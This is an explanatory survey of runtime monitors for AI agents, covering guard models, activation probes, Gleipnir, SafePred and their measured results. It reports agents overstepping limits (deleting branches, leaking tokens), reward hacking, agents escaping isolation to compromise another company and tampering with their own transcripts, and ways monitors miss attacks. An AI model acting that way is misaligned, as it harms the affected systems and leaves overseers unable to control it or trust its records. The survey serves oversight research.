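# Fast Classifiers and Reasoning Monitors for Watching AI Agents at Run Time

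## What a runtime monitor does and how monitors differ

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to search files, run commands, browse the web or send messages. It takes many such steps before returning a result. A runtime monitor scores or blocks the agent's actions while the agent is working. Developers want one because they cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes blocking an agent's actions before they cause harm as a core approach to oversight, and notes that the monitor is now commonly a language model too.

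Most recorded failures are mundane. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the monitor in the company's coding agent, lists incidents in which an agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a production database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness. An agent can also misjudge what an action will affect, obey instructions that an attacker planted in a web page, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic says it does not currently see the last of these in practice but tests for it.

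### The agent loop

Agents run in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the program executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final message. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

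In each round, the agent observes its environment and proposes an action, which the program then executes. Until it is executed, the action exists only as text and has not changed any file or account. A monitor that blocks actions has to check them at this point.

The full record of a run (instructions, actions, tool outputs and messages) is its trajectory. The part that exists before the next action runs is the prefix. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, write it compactly. If $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action it then proposes, the prefix is

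$$H_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

and the monitor receives the task instruction, $H_t$ and $a_t$. Their monitor returns one of three decisions: pass, block, or hold, which interrupts the agent when the evidence is weak or has built up over several steps. Other monitors only allow or block.

Designers often withhold part of this material. The monitor in *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (Ferrao and Kumar, 2026) reads the user's messages, the agent's messages and the tool outputs, but not the agent's private reasoning, because future models may reason in a form that can't be read. Anthropic's classifier gets only the user's messages and the bare tool calls. It leaves out the agent's prose, which could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the tool outputs, where attackers plant instructions. As a result, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent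 looked up a job number or made it up. Activation probes, small classifiers that read the internal activity of the monitored model, need no text from the agent, but they do need access to that model.

### Before the action or after it

A synchronous monitor must answer before the action runs, while an asynchronous monitor reviews the action, or the whole trajectory, afterwards. Redwood Research studies how to use AI models safely even if they are hostile. Its *Blocking live failures with synchronous monitors* bases the choice between the two on the monitor's purpose. If the purpose is detection, which means understanding misbehaviour and preventing a repeat, a slow answer does no harm. If the purpose is to prevent the damage from a particular action, delay can matter a great deal, depending on two properties of the threat.

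How quickly a monitor needs to respond depends partly on the grace period between the start of an attack and the first damage. A backdoor that an agent hides in code does no harm until someone exploits it, so a monitor that finds it the next morning may do as well as one that responds at once. The other factor is how fast damage accumulates after the grace period. Redwood Research's clearest bad case is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because copying them might take only a short time and nobody can get them back. Redwood Research calls threats that do harm quickly and are hard to recover from "live failures", and says it does not know how much of the total risk they make up.

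A monitor that blocks actions delays every action it checks, and it has to run once per action, whereas a reviewer could read a long trajectory in one pass. The system also needs a way to proceed after a block. A person can look at the action, a weaker but trusted model can supply a replacement, or the same model can try again, which gives a hostile model another chance to attack. Claude Code's auto mode returns the refusal to the agent with a reason and lets it look for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops and asks the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, auto mode is now the default on most of the product's individual and team plans, so synchronous monitoring has become an ordinary part of using a coding agent.

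*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) takes a position in between, checking once, just before the agent's reply reaches the user, because checks after every call would add up to a noticeable wait. This check can withhold the reply, but the tool calls behind it have already run. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* examines the far end of the range, where AI companies use monitors to review transcripts of their own internal agents and human reviewers decide what to do about the flagged transcripts.

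### When the thinking happens and what the verdict is about

How quickly a monitor must respond is a separate question from how much of the agent's activity it examines, so a synchronous monitor, which has to be quick, need not judge each action in isolation.

Monitors differ in whether they reason at run time. A precomputed classifier learns from thousands of examples during training, and at run time it turns its input into a score without writing anything. A reasoning monitor writes out an analysis of each case before giving its verdict. Separately, monitors differ in what they judge: the proposed action alone, the action together with the prefix, or a future that the monitor predicts.

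Existing systems cover every combination of what a monitor judges and how much computation it uses. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) lists Llama Guard and GuardAgent among the guardrails that judge only the current call or prompt. Llama Guard is a classifier for harmful content, while GuardAgent has a language model write checking code, which takes a good deal of computation at run time. Ferrao and Kumar's monitor, Gleipnir, scores an entire trajectory in one forward pass (one run of the network over its input). Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, also judge entire trajectories, but with language models that reason in writing first. DreamGuard uses a small recurrent network to predict the state that would follow an action, and takes 25 milliseconds per call. SafePred, as Lin and colleagues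 describe it, uses a full language model to predict consequences.

| When the monitor thinks | Judges one action | Judges the prefix | Judges a predicted future |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training | Llama Guard | Gleipnir | DreamGuard |
| At run time | GuardAgent | Monitors of Storf and colleagues | SafePred |

Gleipnir learned partly from trajectories that Storf and colleagues' software generated. Both kinds of monitor read the transcript without the agent's private reasoning, but they differ in whether the monitor writes out its own reasoning before it gives a score. A fast monitor can therefore still use the history of a run. A monitor can also use history without any machine learning. For example, MonPoly, which *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* discusses, checks hand-written rules against the stream of past events.

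A system can also fit more than one row. Auto mode's classifier first outputs a single yes-or-no token for each action. It then reasons at length only about the flagged actions, using the same transcript.

Monitors in the right-hand column are look-ahead monitors. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes how they fit into the agent's loop. The agent proposes an action, the monitor returns its prediction, and the program executes the action if the prediction permits it. Otherwise the agent receives the feedback and proposes another action, until one passes or the agent reaches a fixed limit on attempts. Look-ahead monitors usually read the prefix too, because a prediction needs a starting point.

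### An example in three steps

Lin and colleagues give an example that clearly shows how the three columns differ. An agent finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder, and later creates a public link to it. To fill in the details, suppose the user asked the agent to send slides to a client, and the file is a list of internal prices.

At the first step, a single-action monitor sees only a request to open a file. Agents open files constantly, and auto mode allows file reads without consulting its classifier. A prefix monitor also sees the user's request, but nothing in it makes the read alarming. A look-ahead monitor has to predict what the agent will do next, and most plausible predictions are innocent, such as checking a figure.

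The second step moves the file from one folder to another. A single-action monitor would classify this as routine. The prefix monitor's input now includes an internal file, a request that concerns an outside client, and a folder that holds material for sharing. Together these may suggest a leak, but nothing harmful has happened yet. This step is the look-ahead monitor's best chance to do what the others cannot, which is to predict that the price list will go out with the slides and hold the move. That prediction could be wrong, since an agent that only needed the prices for a private summary would have taken the same two steps.

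The agent then tries to create a public link to the file. The single-action monitor receives a request to share a file from the workspace folder, and the path doesn't show where the file came from. It could block all public links, but that would block the slides too. The prefix monitor can connect this call with the first one and block it. The look-ahead monitor should also block it by predicting that strangers would be able to read the prices.

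A monitor needs memory to prevent this leak, but a synchronous prefix monitor can do so without foresight. Lin and colleagues define the first hazard step as the earliest step whose action would cause a concrete harm if it ran. Here that is the third step, and blocking it would prevent the leak. Foresight allows an earlier warning, which is more useful when the final step is hard to recognise as harmful. An asynchronous monitor would detect the link only after it had been created. Deleting the link might still be enough if nobody had opened it, which is an example of Redwood Research's grace period.

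The outcome in the example also depends on what the monitor is allowed to read. Auto mode's classifier receives a folder name that marks the file as internal, because the name appears in a tool call, but it never receives a "confidential" heading inside the file.

### Scores, thresholds and the measures built on them

Most of these monitors produce a score. Storf and colleagues ask for a whole number from 1 to 10. Gleipnir's score comes from the values $z_1$ and $z_0$ that the network assigns to the tokens "1" (harmful) and "0" (benign) as the next piece of text:

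$$s = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_0} + e^{z_1}}$$

The monitor gives each case a score between 0 and 1 and flags every case that scores at or above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones.

For example, a monitor might check 1,000 runs, 100 of them harmful, and flag 80 of the harmful runs and 45 of the harmless ones. Four measures describe this result.

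- Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. Some authors give the false-negative rate instead, which is what remains, 20%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are really harmful: 80 of 125, or 64%.
- F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, here 0.71. It is low whenever either of the two is low.

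Precision, and therefore F1, depends on how common harm is in the data. The same monitor would have a precision of 94% on a test set in which half the examples are harmful.

Auto mode's published figures show a trade-off between false positives and misses. Its quick first stage wrongly flags 8.5% of ordinary tool calls and misses 6.6% of the overeager actions that Anthropic collected from real sessions. Adding the reasoning stage lowers the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raises the miss rate to 17%. The miss rates are rough because there were only 52 overeager actions.

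Such rates mean little unless the unit is stated. If errors are independent, a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action gives a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block over a run of 200 harmless actions. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) therefore asks developers to report alarm rates for the unit that matters in operation, at thresholds calibrated on separate data. Lin and colleagues set their thresholds using the distribution of scores on safe trajectories.

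To compare monitors without settling on one threshold, researchers sweep it across its whole range and plot recall against the false-positive rate. The area under that curve, the AUROC, is a common summary. But it gives equal weight to regions where a monitor would flag half of all harmless work, and nobody would run it there. Storf and colleagues therefore keep only the part of the curve up to a false-positive rate of 20%. Writing $R(f)$ for the recall at false-positive rate $f$, the measure is

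$$\text{pAUROC@20} = \frac{1}{0.2}\int_0^{0.2} R(f)\,df$$

Dividing by 0.2 gives the mean recall over false-positive rates from 0 to 20%. A perfect monitor has a recall of 1 throughout and scores 1. A monitor that assigns scores at random flags harmful and harmless cases at the same rate whatever the threshold, so $R(f) = f$. The area under this line is a triangle's, ½ × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02, and dividing by 0.2 gives 0.1. The best prompts that Storf and colleagues found with a simple search reached 0.853 and 0.866, well above chance.

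The average can hide large differences at low false-positive rates. A monitor with 90% recall at every false-positive rate scores 0.9, and so does one that catches nothing below a 2% rate and everything above it. At a 1% rate, the first catches nine harmful cases in ten and the second catches none. Storf and colleagues call the 20% limit "a pragmatic cut-off", and it is high for a deployed product; auto mode's false-positive rate is 0.4%, a fiftieth of that limit. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* reports an exploratory case in which a change to the training objective lowered a monitor's AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but, at a threshold calibrated for 10% false positives, raised its recall from 78% to 81% and reduced false alarms. A variant aimed at 5% did worse, with recall falling from 72% to 57%.

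## The case for precomputed classifiers

People who favour precomputed classifiers argue mainly that they let developers check more of what agents do. A monitor can only stop what it checks, and developers limit how often they run one that is slow or expensive. Ferrao and Kumar open with an incident from July 2026, in which AI agents under internal evaluation at OpenAI broke out of their isolation and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had monitors that read its agents' written reasoning and would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it did not run them on those evaluations. Ferrao and Kumar don't say that cost was the reason, but they propose making monitoring cheap enough to check every trajectory, or every action, instead of a sample.

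Precomputed classifiers save work at run time by moving the hardest judgements into training. People or a strong model judge some thousands of trajectories once, and a smaller model learns to reproduce the verdicts. This works only if the smaller model can learn the verdicts without the reasoning that might justify them, and if agents' later behaviour resembles the training examples. The evidence that both conditions hold is better than a sceptic might expect, though it is patchy.

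### Guard models

*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) defines a guard model as a separate model specialised for safety that runs beside the main model and assesses its inputs or outputs. Meta's Llama Guard, an early example, was made for chat and classifies whether the last message of a conversation is safe. This works poorly for agents, because an agent can delete the wrong folder partway through a task and still finish with a harmless summary.

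*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, changes what the guard has to judge. If $t_i$ is the $i$-th step of a trajectory, meaning an action together with what the agent observed, the correct label is

$$y = \text{unsafe} \iff \text{at least one step } t_i \text{ is unsafe}$$

Learning this takes many labelled trajectories, which the team generated. For each one, its software picks one of 8 sources of risk, one of 14 ways for the agent to fail and one of 10 types of harm. It also sets in advance whether the agent will notice the danger or fall for it. Language models then write a plan and simulate the user, the agent and the tools. The dataset holds more than 100,000 trajectories, and automatic checks kept about 52% of what the software produced. The team then trained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to give the right label by minimising $-\log \pi(y \mid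 x)$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label $y$ given trajectory $x$.

On ATBench, a set of 500 trajectories, half of them unsafe, Llama Guard 3 flagged only 6.8% of the unsafe ones. The 4-billion-parameter AgentDoG flagged 95.6%, with a precision of 90.5%. This comparison favors AgentDoG, because its training data and ATBench were generated by the same method, although with different tools. On R-Judge, an older benchmark from another group, AgentDoG's recall was still much higher than Llama Guard 3's (98.0% against 46.4%), so training on trajectories seems to help. But Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model given only a prompt, had a slightly higher F1 on R-Judge than AgentDoG (95.3% against 92.7%).

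The newest models in the family, from *AgentDoG2* (2026), give a verdict without first writing the analysis that the *AgentDoG 1.5* models produced. Average accuracy over three benchmarks rose at all five model sizes, by between 0.3 points (80.3% to 80.6%) and 10.2 points (69.4% to 79.6%), but F1 fell slightly at three of the sizes. The training data also changed, so the accuracy gains can't be credited to dropping the analysis.

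A variant called AgentDoG-Jev gives a cleaner comparison. It starts from the trained AgentDoG 1.5 models, uses the same training data with the analyses removed, and decides in one forward pass. Average F1 rose for four of the five versions while average accuracy fell for four of them, as one would expect if the models had started to flag more of everything. On ATBench-Pro, a benchmark of long trajectories, the 8-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 57.4%. A monitor that flagged every trajectory would get 57%, because about 40% of them are unsafe. The 4-billion-parameter version improved on both accuracy and F1 there, with F1 rising from 52.4% to 68.9%. AgentDoG-Jev returns a confidence with each verdict, so a developer could correct some of the over-flagging by raising the threshold.

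Written analysis may be more useful for explaining a harm than for detecting it. On ATBench, AgentDoG-Jev became worse at naming the source of the risk at all four sizes tested, and *AgentDoG2* suggests that the analysis had helped trace a risk through the trajectory. AgentDoG-Step, the version that judges each action before it runs, keeps a brief analysis and is therefore a reasoning monitor.

### Activation probes

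A guard model has to read the transcript from scratch. But the monitored model has already processed that text, and a probe reuses the result. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, the token's activation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the simplest probe, which takes the activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of the $n$ tokens at one middle layer and computes

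$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights learned from labelled examples. The probe adds a constant to $f$, converts the result to a score between 0 and 1, and flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold. The model computes the activations anyway, so the only extra work is this weighted sum. Running a second model of similar ability over every interaction could double the computation.

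The team at Google DeepMind built its probes to detect users who ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, and the company has since deployed such probes in its public products. The team's probes read prompts, not agent actions, but the main failure the team found would matter for agents too. The simple probe missed 13.7% of attacks in short prompts. When the team put the request inside whole code repositories, in prompts of up to about a million tokens, the probe missed 99.1%.

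This follows from the formula. A hundred tokens that contribute 5 each raise the average by 0.5 in a 1,000-token prompt, but by less than 0.001 in a 900,000-token prompt. Agent trajectories are often like the longer prompt, with one bad command in a large amount of tool output.

Kramár and colleagues fixed most of this by scoring every window of ten tokens and keeping the highest score. Their selected probe missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. Keeping the highest score risks false alarms on longer texts, which offer more chances for a fluke. Another of their designs missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. On a weighted error rate, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss, the selected probe scored 2.64%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to do the same job, scored 2.04%, and the smaller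 Flash Lite scored 3.71%. The error bars are wide, so the probe is not clearly better or worse than the prompted models.

A second advantage of probes is that they don't depend on what the agent writes. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, makes this argument for agents in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026). It points out that models involved in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Goodfire studied reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the intended task, and found it in 50 to 96% of runs across three open models and three common agent benchmarks. Those figures include a good deal of mild behaviour, such as copying a memorised solution after being told to solve the problem independently.

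To find a signal, Goodfire used simple synthetic code examples and a method called difference-in-means, which takes the average activation over examples that show a behaviour and subtracts the average over examples that don't. The result is a direction in activation space, and a new activation's score is how far it lies along that direction. To check whether the direction reflected some accident of the examples, Goodfire looked for the internet text that activated it most strongly. It found passages about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests and about a program that cheated by hiding information in an image. Goodfire reports that its probes detect reward hacks that monitors of written reasoning miss, and that they work well beyond the data they were trained on.

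"Know" is a strong word for evidence that a signal associated with cheating accompanies the behaviour, though that signal is enough for a monitor. Good results from probes in general also call for caution. Precision depends on how common the behaviour is, so high precision when at least half of all runs contain it is weak evidence of high precision where harm is rare. A probe can also succeed by detecting surface features. Ferrao and Kumar trained a probe on the activations of their own monitor to detect lying in a simulated laboratory, and it reached an AUROC of 0.99, but a classifier that only counted words reached 0.994.

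### How Gleipnir learns a decision

A company that rents an agent from another developer usually can't access the agent's activations, but Gleipnir needs only the transcript. Ferrao and Kumar built it in two sizes, with 4 and 27 billion parameters, from open Qwen models. They took their training trajectories from an earlier project by Sinha and colleagues. The monitors in that project learned to write an analysis that ended in a score from 0 to 10, while Gleipnir leaves out the analysis.

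The monitor receives an instruction that describes harmful behaviour, followed by the trajectory. The software begins the reply with the word "Prediction:" and reads $z_1$ and $z_0$, the network's values for "1" (harmful) and "0" (benign). Dividing the top and bottom of the earlier score formula by $e^{z_1}$ gives

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_0)}} = \sigma(z_1 - z_0)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Only the gap between the two values matters. A gap of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88.

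Reading the verdict from two tokens helps even before any training. On the benchmarks described below, an untrained 9-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.698 with this method and 0.486 when asked for a whole number from 0 to 10. Letting the model write an analysis first raised the whole-number score to 0.666 but barely changed the two-token score, which was 0.692. Ferrao and Kumar suspect that a number from 0 to 10 mixes how sure the monitor is with how bad the behaviour is. These results come from one small model, and a stronger one might benefit more from writing an analysis first.

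The frontier model Kimi K3 served as the teacher. It read each of 8,688 trajectories with a detailed description of what counts as harmful and answered with a single token. Ferrao and Kumar used the probability $p$ that it gave to "1" as the training target. The teacher wrote no analysis either, so Gleipnir learns a stronger model's immediate judgement. Its results don't show whether a small model could also learn conclusions that a strong one reaches only after long reasoning.

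Each trajectory also came with a label from its original dataset. Ferrao and Kumar removed the 852 trajectories on which the teacher's verdict ("harmful" when $p \geq 0.5$) disagreed with this label, leaving 7,836. One run of the small monitor scored 0.896 on the validation set with the filter, compared with 0.846 without it. The gain on the held-out benchmarks was only 0.012, less than the spread between repeated runs. They also did not compare the filter with removing the same number of trajectories at random. Some of the discarded trajectories were presumably mislabelled, but others may have been hard cases that the teacher got wrong, and those would be useful for training.

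Training then adjusts the monitor to reduce the cross-entropy between its score and the teacher's probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -p \ln s - (1-p)\ln(1-s)$$

Suppose the teacher gives a trajectory $p = 0.9$, and the half-trained monitor produces $z_1 = 1.9$ and $z_0 = 1.5$. The gap is 0.4, so $s = 0.599$, and the loss is

$$-0.9 \ln 0.599 - 0.1 \ln 0.401 \approx 0.461 + 0.091 \approx 0.553$$

The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is $s - p$, here about −0.30, so training widens the gap and raises the score. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.325 at $s = 0.9$ and would rise to 0.470 if the score overshot to 0.99. With a plain label of 1 as the target, the loss would keep falling until $s = 1$, and the monitor would learn to give scores near 1 even to cases that the teacher scored as slightly doubtful.

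The teacher's probabilities clearly helped the small monitor, which averaged 0.792 on the held-out benchmarks with them and 0.716 with plain labels, over three runs each. For the 27-billion-parameter monitor, with one run each, the two methods scored almost the same (0.909 and 0.904), and plain labels did better on the validation set. So the larger monitor may not have needed a teacher if good labels were available.

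### The result on six benchmarks

Ferrao and Kumar tested Gleipnir on 6,395 trajectories from six benchmarks it was not trained on. The benchmarks cover agents that obey instructions planted in tool outputs, sabotage or steal data while using a computer, weaken the security of infrastructure code, corrupt machine-learning research, or tamper with the code that runs a model.

| Monitor | Mean pAUROC@20 | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
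|---|---|---|
| Gleipnir 27B | 0.951 | 87.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, writing an analysis first | 0.942 | not reported |
| Kimi K3, the teacher, one token | 0.908 | 85.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, before training, one token | 0.890 | 80.4% |
| Gleipnir 4B | 0.770 | 60.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the best reasoning monitor in the comparison. Its score lies inside Gleipnir's 95% interval, 0.941 to 0.960, so the two are tied, though Gleipnir costs well under a hundredth as much. Ferrao and Kumar copied the Opus score from Sinha and colleagues, who gave no recall at a 1% false-positive rate, so the tie holds only for the average over false-positive rates up to 20%. The inputs may also have differed, because the published benchmark files contain almost none of the agents' messages to the user, and Ferrao and Kumar could not be certain that Sinha and colleagues had used the same files.

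Much of Gleipnir's ability was present before it was trained as a monitor. The unmodified Qwen model, read out in the same way, reached 0.890. This supports the view that a single pass can be enough, but suggests that the teacher's stored judgement accounts for less of the performance. Fine-tuning still improved on what a probe could get from the same base model. The best probe reached 0.896, compared with 0.935 for Gleipnir at the same numerical precision.

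Nearly all of the student's lead over its teacher, Kimi K3, comes from a single task, in which an agent books conference flights and, in the attack runs, puts almost everyone on one expensive airline. It is debatable whether those runs are harmful, because the user had told the agent to book whatever flights it thought best. Without that task, the two monitors score 0.972 and 0.969, so the lead does not show that the student is the better monitor.

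Length is a more serious limit. Sinha and colleagues dropped every trajectory over 28,000 tokens. This removed 650 of the 1,500 trajectories in SHADE-Arena, a benchmark of covert sabotage and data theft, but at most 4% of any other benchmark. Among the remaining SHADE-Arena trajectories, Kimi K3 scored 0.663 on the shortest quarter and 0.499 on the longest. Long runs are not unusual, since the trajectories in ATBench-Pro, the benchmark in *AgentDoG2*, average about 57,500 tokens.

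The six benchmarks have also become too easy to show which of the best monitors is better, as Ferrao and Kumar acknowledge. Gleipnir misses most of the harmful runs on harder tests, which involve reward hacking by other agents and attacks designed to evade monitors. Opus 4.6 is also no longer a demanding comparison, since Ferrao and Kumar did part of their research with the newer Claude Opus 5.5.

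Finally, the main test scored finished trajectories, but the coverage argument is about checking each action before it runs. Ferrao and Kumar replayed 96 trajectories with a check before every tool call, about 20 per trajectory, but measured time and cost rather than how many attacks the monitor would have stopped. The closest evidence is a small test in which the monitor read each run only up to the first cheating action. Gleipnir 27B flagged 84% of 57 cheats and none of 239 runs without one, though the agent had openly described almost every cheat in its code or comments.

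## The case for monitors that reason and look ahead

A precomputed classifier learns from cases that have already been collected and labelled. Advocates of reasoning and look-ahead monitors answer that many harmful actions look just like ordinary ones and do harm only through their consequences. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sets up a Python project by changing the operating system's own version of Python. This looks like a harmless upgrade and gets the code running, but it also breaks the package manager and other services that depend on the old version, and the repair may mean reinstalling the system. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans to update a graphics driver so that it can train a model. The update would disable 3D-lighting software that the agent had set up in an earlier task. To object to either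 action, a monitor has to work out a consequence that is not in the transcript.

In *SeerGuard*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give some evidence of how often danger is hidden like this. They sorted the 150 high-risk tasks in MobileSafetyBench, a test for agents that operate phones. Only 14 had a dangerous instruction from the user, such as a request to text someone a death threat. The other 136 had instructions that looked innocent, such as checking the latest post in a notes app, and the danger arose as the agent carried them out. Their published scores imply that one agent completed about 43% of the high-risk tasks without protection and 38% when a monitor screened only the instructions. Checking each action brought this down to about 13%. So a monitor has to check actions in context, but a classifier like Gleipnir does that too. The figures are weaker evidence that a monitor has to predict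 what will happen.

Advocates also point out that rules change. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes models that reason about a policy the developer writes and supplies at run time. A company that forbids its agents to share price lists could later allow it for approved clients by editing a paragraph. If the old rule existed only in a classifier's training labels, the company would need new labels and would have to retrain the classifier. Gleipnir also receives a written description of harmful behaviour with each trajectory, so the contrast is not absolute. According to TechInformed, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks.

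Finally, a written analysis can explain why the monitor blocked an action. An agent can learn what to change from a sentence about a confidential file, but not from a score of 0.93. A human reviewer can also check the sentence against the transcript.

### From analysis to score

A reasoning monitor is often a general-purpose language model prompted with a policy or a description of harm, the user's request, and as much of the trajectory as the designer allows. The model writes its analysis before its verdict, and each sentence becomes part of its input, so later conclusions can build on earlier ones. At the third step of the price-list example, the case for blocking depends on combining three observations that the analysis might include: the file came from an internal folder two steps earlier, anyone could open a public link, and the user asked only for slides.

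OpenAI uses such a monitor on its own coding agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking, examines the agents' tool use and internal reasoning after each session, and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers. This monitor is asynchronous, but the same kind of model can run before each action if the developer accepts the delay.

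Designers turn the verdict into a score in different ways. The simplest is to ask for a number, as Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) do in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*. Their monitor gives the probability, as a whole number from 0 to 100, that the agent will carry out an attacker's planted instruction. Xiong and colleagues' monitor writes two to four sentences and then one of three labels: safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Only "unsafe" blocks the action, so the one way for a developer to make the monitor stricter is to block "potentially unsafe" actions too. Chen and colleagues have the model list the policies the action would violate, and a fixed rule converts the list into a risk score.

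### The look-ahead step and the gate

Look-ahead monitors add a forecast before the verdict. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* gives a general notation for this. A world model $W$ takes the context $x_t$ (the request and the prefix), the proposed action $a_t$, the safety policies $\mathcal{P}$ and a horizon $h$, and returns

$$\hat r_{t,h} = W(x_t, a_t, \mathcal{P}; h) = (\hat y_{t,h},\ \hat V_{t,h},\ \hat e_{t,h})$$

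Here $\hat y$ is a yes-or-no prediction of risk, $\hat V$ is the set of policies that the agent would violate, and $\hat e$ is a written explanation. The horizon $h$ counts actions, starting with the proposed one, so $h = 1$ concerns the immediate result of that action and $h = 2$ concerns the next action. A gate $G$ then computes $b_t = G(\hat r_{t,h})$, the decision to admit the action or return it to the agent for revision.

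In the price-list example, suppose the only policy is that internal documents must stay inside the company. At the second step, the agent proposes to move the price list into the workspace folder. With $h = 1$, the world model predicts only that the file will be in that folder, which doesn't violate the policy, so the gate admits the move. With $h = 2$, it may predict that the agent will then share the file through a public link. In that case, $\hat y$ is "risky", $\hat V$ contains the policy, and $\hat e$ is the explanation that strangers could read the prices. The gate returns the move with this explanation, and the agent proposes to put only the slides in the folder.

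The world model can answer the $h = 2$ question directly, or it can write out the first result and predict the next step from that. Writing out each step makes the forecast easier to inspect, but an early mistake affects everything after it. Some systems omit the gate and only show the forecast to the agent, which may ignore it. Showing the forecast could help an agent that makes honest mistakes, but it would not stop one that intends harm.

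### SafePred

Chen and colleagues built SafePred to guard agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. A language model first extracts rules from the developer's safety documents, merges duplicates and adds a general rule that every action must serve the user's goal. For each proposed action, another prompted language model, called the world model, receives a text description of the current screen, the action, the task, the rules, up to seven recent steps and the agent's current plan.

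SafePred then writes two forecasts. The short-term forecast describes what will change on the screen. The long-term forecast describes whether the action brings the task closer to completion, obstructs a later step, or does something the agent can't undo. The long-term forecast is a judgement about the current step. Chen and colleagues chose not to simulate one future screen after another because they consider such simulations unreliable when web pages change or attackers interfere.

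If the risk score exceeds a threshold, SafePred adds the explanation and a suggested alternative to the agent's prompt, and the agent proposes a new action for that step. The agent also rewrites its plan for the whole task, so the warning still has an effect several steps later.

In one published example, a user had asked the agent to indent lines 2 to 10 of a program. An attacker had placed text on the screen telling the agent to stop immediately, and the agent was about to declare failure. The world model predicted no change on the screen in the short term, but predicted that giving up would leave the task permanently unfinished. It listed two violated policies and a risk score of 0.8, and advised the agent to ignore the text, select the lines and press Tab. In another case, it predicted that the agent would enter the word "password" as an administrator's password, which could then end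 up in logs or scripts. After the feedback, the agent stopped and waited for the user to type the real password.

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on OS-Harm, which covers misbehaviour and planted instructions on a desktop computer, and WASP, which plants instructions in web pages. They compared it with HarmonyGuard, which also checks actions against policies and gives feedback but makes no forecasts. Both monitors ran on Qwen3-Max, and the agent was always GPT-4o.

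| Monitor | OS-Harm: kept to policy | OS-Harm: completed task | WASP: kept to policy | WASP: completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred was better on every measure, and unlike many monitors it raised the share of tasks that the agent completed. But these results are weaker evidence for the value of foresight than they seem. Chen and colleagues class all the WASP attacks as short-term risks, and HarmonyGuard prevented most of the violations there without forecasting. SafePred's lead on policy compliance is four tasks out of 84.

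Only 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks involve long-term risk, and the unguarded agent kept to policy on 41 of them. SafePred prevented the other three violations. A general safety warning in the agent's prompt also prevented them, but the agent then completed only one of the 44 tasks. The paper reports a 35% completion rate for SafePred on these tasks, but that is also its figure for all 100 tasks, and the other data imply 11 of 44, or 25%. The unguarded agent completed 10. When SafePred ran without its long-term forecast, the results matched those of the unguarded agent, with three violations and 10 completed tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks contain little delayed harm, so a fair test of their main claim may need a new benchmark.

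Several monitors also labeled each step of recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right on 90.6% of steps and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe ones. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, which reasons about a policy but does not forecast, was right on 89.4% of steps and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the safe ones. On this test at least, most of the benefit seems to come from reasoning about the policy.

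### What other look-ahead monitors add

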